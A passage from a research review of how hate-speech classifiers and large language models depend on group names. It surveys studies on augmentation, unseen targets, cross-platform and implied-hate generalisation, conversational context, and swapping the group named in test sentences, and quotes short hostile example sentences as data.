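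Another option is to generate more training text. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) began with 1,000 labelled posts and added about 30,000 artificial ones. Language models wrote some of these, and in half of the set-ups they were given the name of the target category to write about. Others were simple edits of the original posts, such as replacing a word with a synonym or deleting one. As a control, they trained a classifier on the same 1,000 posts repeated to make 31,000. The table gives F1 for hateful posts, averaged over five runs.

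| Target category | 1,000 posts | Same posts repeated | Simple edits added | Edits and targeted generated posts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Race | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Origin | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Religion | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Disability | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Age | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Repetition alone produced most of the gain from simple edits for origin and religion, so much of that gain probably came from longer training rather than new information about the groups. The evidence that the artificial posts themselves helped is stronger for disability, where repetition accounts for only a third of the gain.

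The content of the generated posts seems to have mattered little. In the set-ups that produced readable text, annotators who checked samples found that only 36% to 66% of posts were about the requested category. The language model T5, when given a few sample posts but no fine-tuning, produced nothing that the annotators considered realistic, yet adding its output raised overall F1 as much as any other generated text did. The added noise may simply have stopped the classifier from memorising 1,000 posts. On *HateCheck*, the best combination raised F1 for disabled people from 0.11 to 0.53, but results varied widely between runs. All seven *HateCheck* groups belong to categories covered by the training data, so none of the targets was unseen.

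### Leaving groups out of debiased training

Chen, Risius and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, compared debiasing methods by removing two groups or categories at a time completely from the training data, then testing the classifiers on posts that mentioned at least one of the two. Half of the test posts were hateful, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

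GetFair extends the adversarial training that Schäfer and colleagues used by adding a filter that removes signs of the targeted group from BERT's representation of a post. An ordinary filter learns only from the groups in the training data. GetFair adds a network that builds a separate filter for each group from a pretrained list of numbers representing the meaning of the group's name, so it can build one for a group it has never been trained on. Training also makes the filters similar for groups whose names have similar meanings.

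| Groups left out of training | Word senses (Shah and colleagues) | Best of the other four methods | GetFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims and white people | 59% | 69% | 74% |
| Women and Black people | 66% | 71% | 78% |
| Religion and sexuality | 63% | 71% | 71% |
| Age and disability | 64% | 71% | 71% |

The word-sense method, which had helped with some rare groups, did poorly on unseen ones. Its F1 in the first row was 0.36. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it caught only about 23% of the hateful posts. GetFair caught about 70% and wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless posts.

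Chen and colleagues also measured how far each group's error rates departed from the overall rates. With religion and sexuality left out, a rival method called LWBC had the most even error rates. But its accuracy was 50% and its F1 was 0.67, so it must have flagged nearly every post, which explains why its error rates varied so little between groups.

GetFair beat other debiasing methods on some unseen groups, but the comparison included no classifier without debiasing, so it doesn't show whether debiasing improved on ordinary training. GetFair also needs to know which group a post is about, and human labels supplied this in the tests. The labelled data didn't include the unseen groups, but the method relies on pretraining for the meaning of their names. When Chen and colleagues removed the rule about similar names in the first test, F1 hardly changed but error rates became ten times as uneven.

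In *Tad*, Xi and Singh (2024) report results with and without their method. They used HateXplain, a dataset of Twitter and Gab posts labelled by annotators as hateful, offensive or normal. They sorted posts with a single agreed target into three categories (ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation), then trained on two and tested on the third. Tad trains a model to attend to words in a list of 6,287 offensive terms, learns which language is typical of each category, and adjusts training to suit the new category. The table gives BERT's macro F1 over the three labels.

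| Category tested | Trained on the same category | Trained on the other two | Trained on the other two, with Tad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Religion | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

For BERT, Tad recovered about a third of the loss on ethnicity, a fifth on religion and half on sexual orientation. The average gain across eight models was 2.4 points. But Xi and Singh used 20% of the third category's posts to tune the models, so that category was not truly unseen, and tuning on more of its posts generally raised the scores. BERT's pretraining text had also mentioned the groups.

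Using the word list risks encouraging a model to replace one shortcut with another. Xi and Singh found that giving the list too much weight lowered performance, and that some of the remaining errors were friendly posts containing reclaimed slurs. Other methods use unlabelled posts about the new group instead. Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022) tested three of these on HateXplain in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*. According to Xi and Singh, Ludwig and colleagues found that such methods can make a classifier worse when it learns from its own mistaken guesses.

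### A target that became prominent after training

The Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 provided a more natural test, because it prompted many posts about groups that existing datasets hardly covered. Negretti and Raimundo (2024), in *Evaluating Hate Speech Detection to Unseen Target Groups*, collected 1,021,221 tweets from January 2022 to April 2023 by searching for "russia", "ukraine", "putin", "zelensky" and "war". A classifier that other researchers published in 2021 flagged 6% of the tweets as hateful.

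Nobody labelled the tweets by hand, so the 6% does not measure accuracy. Some flagged tweets may attack a government or a politician rather than a people, and the classifier may have missed many attacks on Russians or Ukrainians.

Negretti and Raimundo then sampled 20,000 tweets, half of them flagged, and hid the grammatical subject of each sentence in the input to a second classifier. The classifier's label changed for 7% of the tweets, compared with 33% of machine-written texts about Latinos and 35% of those about people with mental disorders. Negretti and Raimundo suggest that the classifier had learned too little about Slavic groups for their names to trigger a hate label.

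That explanation is doubtful. If a name had been causing the "hateful" label, hiding it should mostly have changed labels from "hateful" to "harmless". Most changes went the other way, including for texts about Latinos, where 28% changed to "hateful" and 5% to "harmless". The second classifier had also been trained on machine-written texts like those about Latinos, so the smaller change may reflect the style of tweets. Slavic groups were probably rare or absent in the labelled data, but any pretrained model had been trained on text about Russia and Ukraine long before the war.

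### Recombining targets and expressions

Yoder and colleagues found that each group attracts its own hostile expressions. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether classifiers therefore struggle to recognise these expressions when they target other groups. For example, comparisons to terrorists usually target Muslims, so a classifier may learn that "are terrorists" is derogatory only in posts about Muslims. Compositional generalisation is the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts, such as "are terrorists" in a post about Czechs.

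The starting dataset was PLEAD, which contains 3,535 English posts in which annotators had marked the phrases that determine the label. In "Artists are parasites", for example, "artists" is the target and "are parasites" is a dehumanising comparison. Each post is labelled as dehumanising, threatening, derogatory, supportive of hate crimes, or not hateful.

From these phrases, Calabrese and colleagues built a much larger artificial dataset called U-PLEAD:

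1. They grouped phrases with similar meanings, so that "burned" and "burn to the ground" count as the same threat. They kept 40 protected targets and 20 sets each of dehumanising comparisons, threats and negative opinions, among other elements.
2. They combined every target with every expression equally often. A protected target with a dehumanising comparison, for instance, gives 40 × 20 combinations, and the basic version of each occurs 16 times.
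3. They added elements that change the label, such as an unprotected target or a statement rejecting the hostile view. Some posts also contain extra phrases that don't affect the label.
4. A language model, Vicuna, turned each combination into a draft post, and GPT-3.5 revised it. This produced 364,261 posts.

The result is a target swap on a very large scale, but with labels that respect the definition of hate speech. Each target and each hostile expression occurs about equally often under all five labels:

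$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{target}) \approx P(\text{label}), \qquad P(\text{label} \mid \text{expression}) \approx P(\text{label}).$$

The weights that Zhang, Bai and colleagues derived achieve only the first of these. In U-PLEAD, neither the group name nor the hostile phrase alone predicts the label, so a classifier has to use the relationship between the parts of the post.

In a first experiment, Calabrese and colleagues found that a model can miss familiar phrases when they appear in new combinations. They trained the language model Gemma-2-9B to find threats. After training on PLEAD, it scored 74 out of 100 on held-out PLEAD posts but 57 on U-PLEAD, even though its training data contained all the threats in the U-PLEAD test posts. It recognised "should be shot" in a post attacking lesbians but missed it in one about Indigenous Australians. After training on a similar number of U-PLEAD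 posts, it scored 76 on U-PLEAD and 73 on PLEAD.

### What the eight TARGET tests hold out

To test the full task, Calabrese and colleagues built TARGET, a benchmark with over 1,000 artificial posts in each of eight tests. The first four cover attacks on targets:

- Test 1 combines new targets with expressions from U-PLEAD. The new protected groups include Mongolians, Nepalese people, Ukrainians, Czechs, Puerto Ricans, veterans and pregnant people.
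- Test 2 combines targets from U-PLEAD with new hostile expressions.
- Test 3 uses familiar targets and expressions but adds new ways of rejecting the hostile view, so all its posts are harmless.
- Test 4 uses new targets and new expressions.

The other four follow the same pattern but replace targets with hateful organisations or ideologies, and attacks with support for hate crimes.

Calabrese and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B either on PLEAD alone or on a mixture of the same size, with 75% of the posts from U-PLEAD. One version of each model predicted the label directly. The other marked the phrases first, and a fixed rule then derived the label from them. The table gives micro F1, which here is roughly the percentage of posts labelled correctly. Each cell shows the score after training on PLEAD, then after training on the mixture.

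| What is new in the test posts | Gemma, label only | Gemma, phrases first | Llama, label only | Llama, phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: targets | 50.6 → 53.4 | 56.3 → 60.1 | 50.9 → 51.9 | 53.8 → 56.0 |
| Test 2: hostile expressions | 56.4 → 56.9 | 60.4 → 59.7 | 56.0 → 53.0 | 59.3 → 58.4 |
| Test 3: rejections of hostility | 59.4 → 70.6 | 75.8 → 63.2 | 70.9 → 72.2 | 68.9 → 63.5 |
| Test 4: targets and expressions | 50.6 → 52.5 | 55.4 → 57.4 | 50.7 → 51.4 | 51.8 → 54.2 |

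The mixture raised both models' scores on new targets by one to four points in both versions. On new expressions, it made little difference or lowered the score. This pattern is consistent with recombination teaching a model to apply known expressions to other groups, but not to recognise expressions absent from its training data.

However, the second test does not compare the models fairly, because Calabrese and colleagues took its "new" expressions from the part of PLEAD that U-PLEAD had left out. Models trained on PLEAD had therefore probably seen many of them, and models trained on the mixture had seen fewer. The expressions were new to models trained only on U-PLEAD, so their results are easier to interpret. These models scored between 50 and 55 on new targets and between 53 and 55 on new expressions, so neither kind of novelty was clearly harder.

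The gains on new targets also call for caution, because Vicuna and GPT-3.5 wrote the posts in both U-PLEAD and TARGET, so training on the mixture also accustomed the models to the style of the test. The study has no control group trained on artificial posts without the balanced combinations, which would have separated the effect of style from that of balance, as the random Wikipedia passages did for Dixon and colleagues. In the phrases-first version, the scoring also favoured the mixture. Models trained on U-PLEAD could give several interpretations of a post, and a hateful post counted as correct if any of them had the right label. In the label-only version, which doesn't have this scoring problem, the gains on new targets were 2.8 points for Gemma and 1.0 for Llama.

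The test's labels and scoring partly explain the low scores. When an expert checked 100 posts from each test, only 76% had the correct label, so even a perfect classifier would score far below 100. A model also gets no credit for labelling a dehumanising post "derogatory", even though it has recognised the hostility.

The third test contains only harmless posts, so its scores measure how often a model avoids false positives. Training the phrases-first version of Gemma on the mixture raised its false positives from 24% to 37% of the posts. It had become better at spotting hostile phrases in unfamiliar contexts, including phrases that writers quoted in order to reject them, and the fixed rule then labelled some of these posts hateful. The label-only version of Gemma improved on this test, but its score on ordinary PLEAD posts fell by 12%, compared with less than 2% for the phrases-first version.

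The new groups in TARGET, such as Ukrainians and veterans, were absent from PLEAD and U-PLEAD, but Gemma and Llama's pretraining data included text about them. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately rely on what the models learned from that text. They cite a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that researchers overestimate how well pretrained models generalise when they treat a word as unknown merely because it is missing from the fine-tuning data. A stricter test would need a group name that came into use only after the model's pretraining ended.

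## Do debiased classifiers hold up on new platforms and in new kinds of text?

A classifier can also fail on groups well covered in its training data when the posts come from a new domain. Researchers often don't distinguish between three changes that can cause this. The posts may come from another platform with its own topics and vocabulary, they may imply hate where the training posts stated it openly, or they may be replies that make sense only alongside the preceding message. A debiasing method can work under one of these changes and fail under another, and some tests combine them. For instance, the news-article test by Kennedy and colleagues changed both the source and the style of writing.

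### Moving to another platform

*Features or Spurious Artifacts?* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2022) provides the most direct test of a change of platform. Ramponi and Tonelli used English posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, of which between 5% and 11% were hateful. They chose datasets whose builders had defined hate speech in similar ways and had not relied only on keyword searches. They also dropped Reddit and Stormfront posts that needed earlier messages to make sense, which largely kept conversational context from affecting the results.

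They first looked for the words most closely tied to hate on each platform, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(t, c) = \log \frac{p(t, c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

Here $t$ is a word or word fragment and $c$ is the hateful class. In the earlier example, where 60% of comments with a group's name were toxic compared with 10% of all comments, the name's PMI would be $\log 6$. Words about race ranked highest on Stormfront, and words about religion ranked highest on Gab. Ramponi and Tonelli rescaled the scores and averaged them across the platforms, and two annotators sorted the top 200 items into four kinds.

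| | Refers to a group | Does not refer to a group |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic: likely to signal hate anywhere | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | "stupid", "filthy", "kill" |
| Spurious: should not signal hate | "muslim", "women", "gay" | "people", "country", "streets" |

The boundary between authentic and spurious items is partly a matter of judgement. For example, "racist" ended up among the authentic items and "racism" among the spurious ones. The annotators' agreement was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they discussed their differences (1 is perfect).

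Ramponi and Tonelli then fine-tuned BERT on one platform at a time, after either deleting or masking the spurious items in the training posts. Masking replaces every listed word with the same special symbol, which preserves the fact that the sentence has a subject. "[GROUP] are a pest" becomes "▢ are a pest" when masked and "are a pest" when the word is deleted. The test posts keep their original words, so they never contain the symbol. The table gives averages over all combinations of platforms. "False positives" means the percentage of harmless posts with a listed group term that BERT flagged.

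| Training | Macro F1, same platform | Macro F1, other platforms | False positives, same platform | False positives, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.6 | 64.0 | 17.4 | 23.6 |
| Group terms deleted | 72.0 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Group terms masked | 72.3 | 62.0 | 9.1 | 11.8 |
| Other spurious items deleted | 72.7 | 63.9 | 18.0 | 25.6 |
| Other spurious items masked | 72.8 | 63.9 | 16.5 | 23.2 |

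Masking group terms halved false positives on other platforms. But BERT's F1 fell by almost ten points when it was tested on another platform, and none of the methods recovered any of that loss on average. Training only on the third of posts on which BERT's predictions varied most worsened both false positives and F1.

Testing a classifier only on the platform it was trained on can badly understate how often it flags harmless posts that contain a group term. The uncorrected model trained on Twitter flagged 11% of such posts on Twitter, but 30% on Reddit, 40% on Stormfront and 42% on Gab. With the group terms masked, these rates fell to 5%, 13%, 12% and 24%, respectively.

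False positives were easier to fix than cross-platform accuracy because many of the same groups come up on all four platforms, so a list of only 40 spurious group terms deals with much of the problem. The loss of accuracy has more varied causes, such as different targets and slang, and hiding about 80 other spurious items did not reduce it.

Group names are also useful evidence on a new platform if people there attack the same groups. Ramponi and Tonelli conclude that the names help performance across platforms, which would explain why F1 fell when they masked the names. During training, BERT probably learns to associate the mask symbol, rather than the names, with hate. Since the symbol never appears in the test posts, BERT is less likely to flag any post about a group, hateful or not. The study doesn't report the rate of missed attacks, but F1 fell even though there were half as many false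 positives, which suggests that the masked models missed more attacks.

Ramponi and Tonelli chose the words to mask using labelled training posts from all four platforms, so the other platforms were not entirely new to the method either. Someone moving to a platform with no labelled posts would have to guess which group terms matter there, although most of the 40 terms would be easy to guess.

### Learning from mistakes on the new data

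A fixed list of group terms misses other words that mislead a classifier. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, therefore compile the list during training, with the help of about 1,000 labelled texts from the new dataset:

1. BERT goes through the original training data once. The method then calculates how much each word contributes to its verdicts.
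2. BERT classifies the labelled texts from the new dataset. The method picks out words that contribute heavily to its false positives but not to its correct "hateful" verdicts, and does the same for false negatives and correct "harmless" verdicts.
3. It keeps only the words that are also among the 500 most influential for that verdict in the original data.
4. On the next pass, training penalises BERT for relying on those words, with a penalty of the same form as the one Kennedy and colleagues used. The method then draws up a new list.

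Bose and colleagues trained on one of three datasets and tested on another, covering all six possible train-test pairs. The ranges in the table come from three ways of measuring a word's contribution.

| Training | Average macro F1 on the new dataset |
|---|---|
| BERT with no correction | 57.3 |
| Kennedy and colleagues' method, with group terms chosen for each dataset | 56.0 |
| Penalty on a longer fixed list of group terms | 57.6 to 58.8 |
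| Penalty on words found from errors | 58.4 to 58.9 |
| Penalty on both | 58.8 to 59.0 |

The best result is 1.7 points above ordinary BERT and only 0.2 above the best result with a fixed list. When the researchers also trained BERT on unlabelled text from the new dataset, the method's advantage grew to as much as 2.7 points, with a score of 60.8 with the penalty and 58.1 without it. Average F1 on the original datasets fell from 71.3 to between 68 and 69, so the method adapts a classifier to one new source but makes it perform somewhat worse on the old one.

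The lists of misleading words show that the name shortcut can also work in reverse, with a classifier treating a group's name as a sign that text is harmless. One dataset consisted mostly of tweets about women, because most of its racist tweets had disappeared from Twitter by the time the researchers collected it. Trained on this dataset, BERT treated "feminist" as a sign of hate but "asian", "chinese" and "lesbian" as signs of harmlessness. It missed a sentence whose writer denied hating Asians but admitted disliking them, and caught it after training with the penalty.

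This experiment does not cleanly test a change of platform, because two of the datasets come from Twitter and annotators wrote the third to fool a classifier. Ordinary BERT scored 85.4 on the tweets about women when trained on other tweets from the same dataset, but 67.5 when trained on the other Twitter dataset. This 18-point drop within Twitter is nearly twice the average drop between platforms in Ramponi and Tonelli's study. Much of what looks like a platform effect may therefore come from differences in topic, collection and labelling.

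### From open to implied hate

People can express the same hostility openly, through insults and threats, or indirectly, through sarcasm, stereotypes and coded language. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) presents CADET, a method designed to recognise both. The language model RoBERTa turns a post into numbers, and CADET splits them into four parts, meant to represent the writer's motivation, the target, the style (explicit or implied) and the setting, such as the platform. CADET uses only the motivation part to classify the post.

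Training penalises overlap between the parts and requires that together they contain enough information to reconstruct the post. It also includes a penalty for changing the verdict when the style changes. CADET switches the style part from explicit to implied or back, then compares the two predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \big(C(z_m) - C(z_m')\big)^2$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, and $z_m$ and $z_m'$ are the motivation part before and after the switch. As written, this penalty is always zero, because the switch leaves the motivation part unchanged. But removing the penalty lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75 in one test, so the code presumably does something the equations leave out.

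Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on one style of text and tested them on the other in four datasets: two from Twitter, one from several platforms and one artificial. Each table cell lists the F1 scores of RoBERTa, the best competing method and CADET, in that order.

| Dataset | Trained on explicit, tested on implied | Trained on implied, tested on explicit |
|---|---|---|
| IsHate (several platforms) | 0.82, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.64, 0.90, 0.92 |
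| Implicit Hate Corpus (Twitter) | 0.53, 0.71, 0.79 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.81 |
| AbuseEval (Twitter) | 0.25, 0.62, 0.67 | 0.65, 0.73, 0.99 |
| DynaHate (artificial) | 0.78, 0.78, 0.84 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 |

CADET came first in all eight tests. Its lead over the best competitor was 0.02 to 0.08 on implied hate, but only 0.01 or 0.02 in three of the four tests on explicit hate. The exception was AbuseEval, where CADET scored 0.99, but that score is hard to interpret. RoBERTa and three similar models had a precision of 0.98 there, although they missed more than half of the hateful posts. Precision that high would be unsurprising if almost all the test posts were hateful, in which case a program that flagged every post would also score about 0.99.

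In a smaller, better-controlled experiment, GPT-4 rewrote 1,000 openly hateful tweets to imply the same hostility towards the same group, and human checkers kept 375 of the rewrites. After training only on explicit hate, CADET scored 0.76 on these, compared with 0.68 for the next best method and 0.56 for HateBERT. This is fairly good evidence that CADET depends less on openly abusive vocabulary than the other methods.

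It is much weaker evidence that CADET ignores group names. The datasets record whether a post is hateful, not what its writer intended, so the "motivation" part could hold any information that predicts the label, including a group name. In two worked examples, CADET assigned probabilities of only 0.01 and 0.10 to the target categories it identified, so it is doubtful that the method had isolated the target well. Zhao and colleagues also did not separately test neutral mentions of groups.

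### Dehumanisation on two platforms and in two languages

Implied hostility is especially important for dehumanisation. To build their dehumanisation dataset, Assenmacher and colleagues took English and German posts written on Twitter and Reddit between 2013 and 2023. They kept those that named a possible target or used a word such as "they" or "those", then searched for likely dehumanisation in three ways:

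- They turned questions from psychological surveys into template sentences and looked for posts with similar meanings.
- They looked for posts similar to dehumanising examples in existing English datasets.
- They had the language model Llama 3.1 write examples, which they used only to find similar real posts.

This produced about 500,000 candidates. The researchers drew 16,000 of them for crowdworkers to label, 4,000 explicit and 4,000 implied in each language. For explicit animal comparisons, 54% of the candidates found with survey templates were dehumanising, compared with 16% of those found through existing datasets. For implied mechanistic dehumanisation, the examples from Llama worked best, and 65% of the candidates found with them were dehumanising.

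This sampling makes some shortcuts less useful, because harmless posts in the dataset also mention people and often resemble the dehumanising ones. After training, most of the models correctly did not flag a remark about earthworms being neither male nor female, so they were not simply reacting to mentions of animals. They did worse on posts that repeat a stereotype to reject it. The labels are also uncertain, with agreement among English annotators at 0.39 for explicit dehumanisation and about 0.29 for the implied forms.

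Assenmacher and colleagues compared 14 methods on test posts that three of the researchers had labelled and discussed. On the English posts, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had the best average F1, 0.77, after fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.76 and a fine-tuned HateBERT 0.74. GPT-4.1, given 20 examples in its prompt but no fine-tuning, reached 0.73. Perspective API and the hate-speech models without fine-tuning did reasonably well on hostile animal comparisons but tended to miss the implied forms.

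The researchers did test a change of language. For explicit dehumanisation, Llama models fine-tuned in English did about as well on German text as models fine-tuned in German, and vice versa. For mechanistic dehumanisation in German, the English-trained model did better than the German-trained one, probably because the English data had 508 positive examples and the German data had 233. However, the main results pool Twitter and Reddit, so they do not show whether a model trained on one platform would work on the other.

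Some posts are too ambiguous for any model to classify with certainty without more context. Assenmacher and colleagues cite a post with the words "they're actually maggots over there", which could be an insult to a group of people or a literal description of maggots.

### Adding the preceding message

The message before a reply can settle such cases. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, give the example of "Keep the hell out", which looks rude on its own but was a reply to someone who had asked for the title of a film. Three experiments from 2020 to 2022 measured how often the preceding message matters. In each, one group of annotators labelled comments with the preceding message shown, and another labelled the same comments without it.

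*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) used comments from Wikipedia discussions, and Xenos and colleagues used the Civil Comments dataset. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) used Reddit comments and added a label for counter-speech (replies that oppose hate).

| Study | Comments | Selection | Labels that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 from Wikipedia | Random | 5.2% |
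| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 Civil Comments | Random | 5.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 from Reddit | Exchanges containing a hate word | 38.3% |

Most comments are plainly harmless with or without the preceding message, so random samples contain few comments whose label it could change. Yu and colleagues looked at heated exchanges, and their third label gave annotators another way to differ. Some of the differences in all three studies must also come from ordinary disagreement between two groups of annotators. None of the studies measured this by showing a second group exactly what the first had seen.

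The direction of the effect varied too. On Wikipedia, showing annotators the preceding message changed the label of nine comments from harmless to toxic and of four from toxic to harmless. In Civil Comments, the share of annotators who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6% when they saw the preceding message. The Civil Comments figures overstate the effect, because ten people rated each comment without the message and only five rated it with the message. If one of the ten called a comment toxic, its score was 10%, which five raters can't produce, so the score had to change even if the message had no effect.

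Annotators needed the preceding message most when identifying counter-speech. Of the Reddit replies labelled counter-speech by annotators who could see that message, annotators who saw only the reply labelled 26% counter-speech, 55% neutral and 19% hateful. For example, "You're a sick person" looks like abuse without the offensive remark it answers.

Adding the preceding comment helped classifiers less than one might expect from the labels. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of adding it and found no consistent improvement. But their 20,000 training and test comments included only about 200 toxic ones, too few to learn from or to detect a modest gain. Xenos and colleagues found that adding the preceding comment reduced Perspective API's errors, but only on comments whose toxicity score had changed by at least 20 percentage points. On Reddit, the preceding comment raised RoBERTa's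 average F1 from 0.58 to 0.61 and its F1 for counter-speech from 0.38 to 0.44.

Showing moderators the preceding message every time would be expensive, so Xenos and colleagues trained BERT to predict which comments people would judge differently if they saw that message. Using only the text of the comments, BERT ranked a comment that people judged differently above one that they did not about 80% of the time.

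These studies did not measure errors for individual groups, so we can only infer how adding the preceding message to the input affects the name shortcut. It could help when a reply such as "They all do that" doesn't name its target. But if a classifier flags any text that contains [GROUP], adding a comment about [GROUP] could also get a polite reply to that comment flagged.

### How often researchers report checks for bias

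Many studies of hate-speech detection do not report a full analysis of bias even on familiar data. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies published between 2017 and 2025. According to the summary, 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Others may have tested for bias but reported it only in part. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report such an analysis. Only 30.4% of the 56 studies fully addressed implied hate.

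## Do large language models rely on group names too?

Most of the classifiers described so far learned their task from a set of labelled posts. A large language model can instead classify posts from a written instruction, which may include a definition of hate speech or a few examples. This removes the best-documented cause of the name shortcut, a task-specific dataset in which most posts about [GROUP] are hateful.

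A large language model may have picked up associations with group names in pretraining, as RoBERTa had in the experiments by Steed and colleagues. Safety training, which teaches a model to avoid offensive or dangerous output, could add more. If its examples feature attacks on some groups much more often than on others, the model may learn to react more strongly to some names than to others.

### Swapping the group in the same sentence

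*Same Sentence, Different Construct* provides the most direct recent test. In September 2026 it gave four models from Chinese companies 421 *HateCheck* templates (325 hateful and 96 harmless), each in seven versions that differed only in the group. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95% on the full test suite. To find out which groups the remaining errors affected, the study calculated an excess error for each group:

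$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{t,g} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{t,h}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of templates, and $e_{t,g}$ is 1 if the model misclassifies template $t$ with group $g$ inserted and 0 if it doesn't. A template adds 1 to the total for women if the model misclassifies only the version about women, and 0 if it misclassifies all seven versions.

The model Hy4 Preview missed attacks on women more often than the same attacks on other groups, by 8.3 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Hy4 Preview also missed attacks on immigrants more often, by 2.9 points. No other gap in missed hate was distinguishable from zero.

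Some of the individual verdict changes may be noise. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, found that trivial changes to the prompt, such as adding a random string, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts from nine leading models. Its items were chosen because models were likely to be uncertain about them, so the rate for blunt *HateCheck* sentences is probably lower. But such noise would not affect verdicts about women more than verdicts about other groups.

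The classic name shortcut, flagging harmless mentions of a group, was much weaker. In 2020, one of the BERT models flagged four out of five neutral mentions. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On matched templates, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which *HateCheck* includes only for some groups. *HateCheck* has been public since then, so newer models may have been trained on its sentences, which would inflate their overall accuracy.

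Each model also had to give a short reason for its verdict. Hy4 classified "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hate speech, but described the same sentence about women as "strong personal dislike". In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught others. In 22 of these, its reason for the miss treated the hostility as personal or denied that it was aimed at a group, while its reason for at least one other version cited a protected group. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, but these show that Hy4 usually detected the hostility in the versions about women that it missed.

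Some of these verdicts are defensible. *HateCheck* labels "I really am just going to murder that woman" as hateful, like the same threat against "that trans person". But "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one adult, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a group. A careful reader could therefore label the two sentences differently, which would mean that swapping the group name can change the correct label. This defence doesn't cover "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

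The study then added *HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics but does not mention immigration status.

| Model and group | Excess missed hate, no definition | Excess missed hate, with definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM, women | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 |

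The falls for women were not statistically significant, although a larger test might confirm a modest benefit. The rise for immigrants was significant. Hy4 missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had caught without the definition. The stated reason was that immigrants were not on the definition's list of groups. So a definition can change a model's verdicts, but the model may miss attacks on groups that the definition doesn't list.

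The models' shared errors also came mostly from applying a broader definition of hate speech than *HateCheck* does. All four models were wrong on the same 26 sentences, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of the 26, they flagged abuse of individuals or non-protected groups, such as "You are human garbage", which *HateCheck* labels non-hateful.

### Telling dehumanisation from other hate

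*Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Claude, GPT, Mistral and Qwen on detecting dehumanisation. It used 906 dehumanising texts from a public hate-speech dataset that also records each text's target. One test mixed these with 906 other texts, some hateful and some harmless. In a harder test, the other 906 texts were all hateful but not dehumanising.

The simplest prompt required a yes-or-no answer. Another included five examples and required the model to label any dehumanisation "blatant" or "subtle", and a third also required an explanation. The table gives accuracy followed by F1 for the dehumanising texts, both out of 100.

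| Model and prompt | Mixed texts | Other texts all hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, yes or no | 68.8, 75.6 | 54.2, 67.8 |
| Claude, five examples, counting only "blatant" | 83.3, 84.7 | 78.4, 81.0 |
| Claude, five examples, counting "blatant" and "subtle" | 67.5, 75.1 | 53.9, 68.0 |
| Claude, examples and explanation, counting only "blatant" | 84.6, 85.8 | 76.9, 80.1 |
| GPT, five examples, counting only "blatant" | 50.0, 48.2 | 49.2, 49.5 |

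Only Claude exceeded an F1 of 80, and only with some prompts. The examples seem to have contributed little. When "subtle" answers counted too, Claude did no better than with the yes-or-no question, so most of the gain came from having a second category for borderline cases. Still, a different set of five examples lowered Claude's accuracy on the harder test from 78% to 71%.

GPT was only as accurate as guessing. This result is hard to interpret because GPT-4 had reached 80% on a similar mixture in the first version of the paper (Zhang, Harris and Moosavi, 2024).

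On the harder test, even with their best prompts, Claude wrongly labelled 35% of the other hateful texts as dehumanising and Mistral 74%. Most of these errors were on derogation, texts that insult or demean a group. Claude called 43% of these texts dehumanising and Mistral 80%. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dehumanising. The guidelines by Engelmann and colleagues, for example, would include some derogation.

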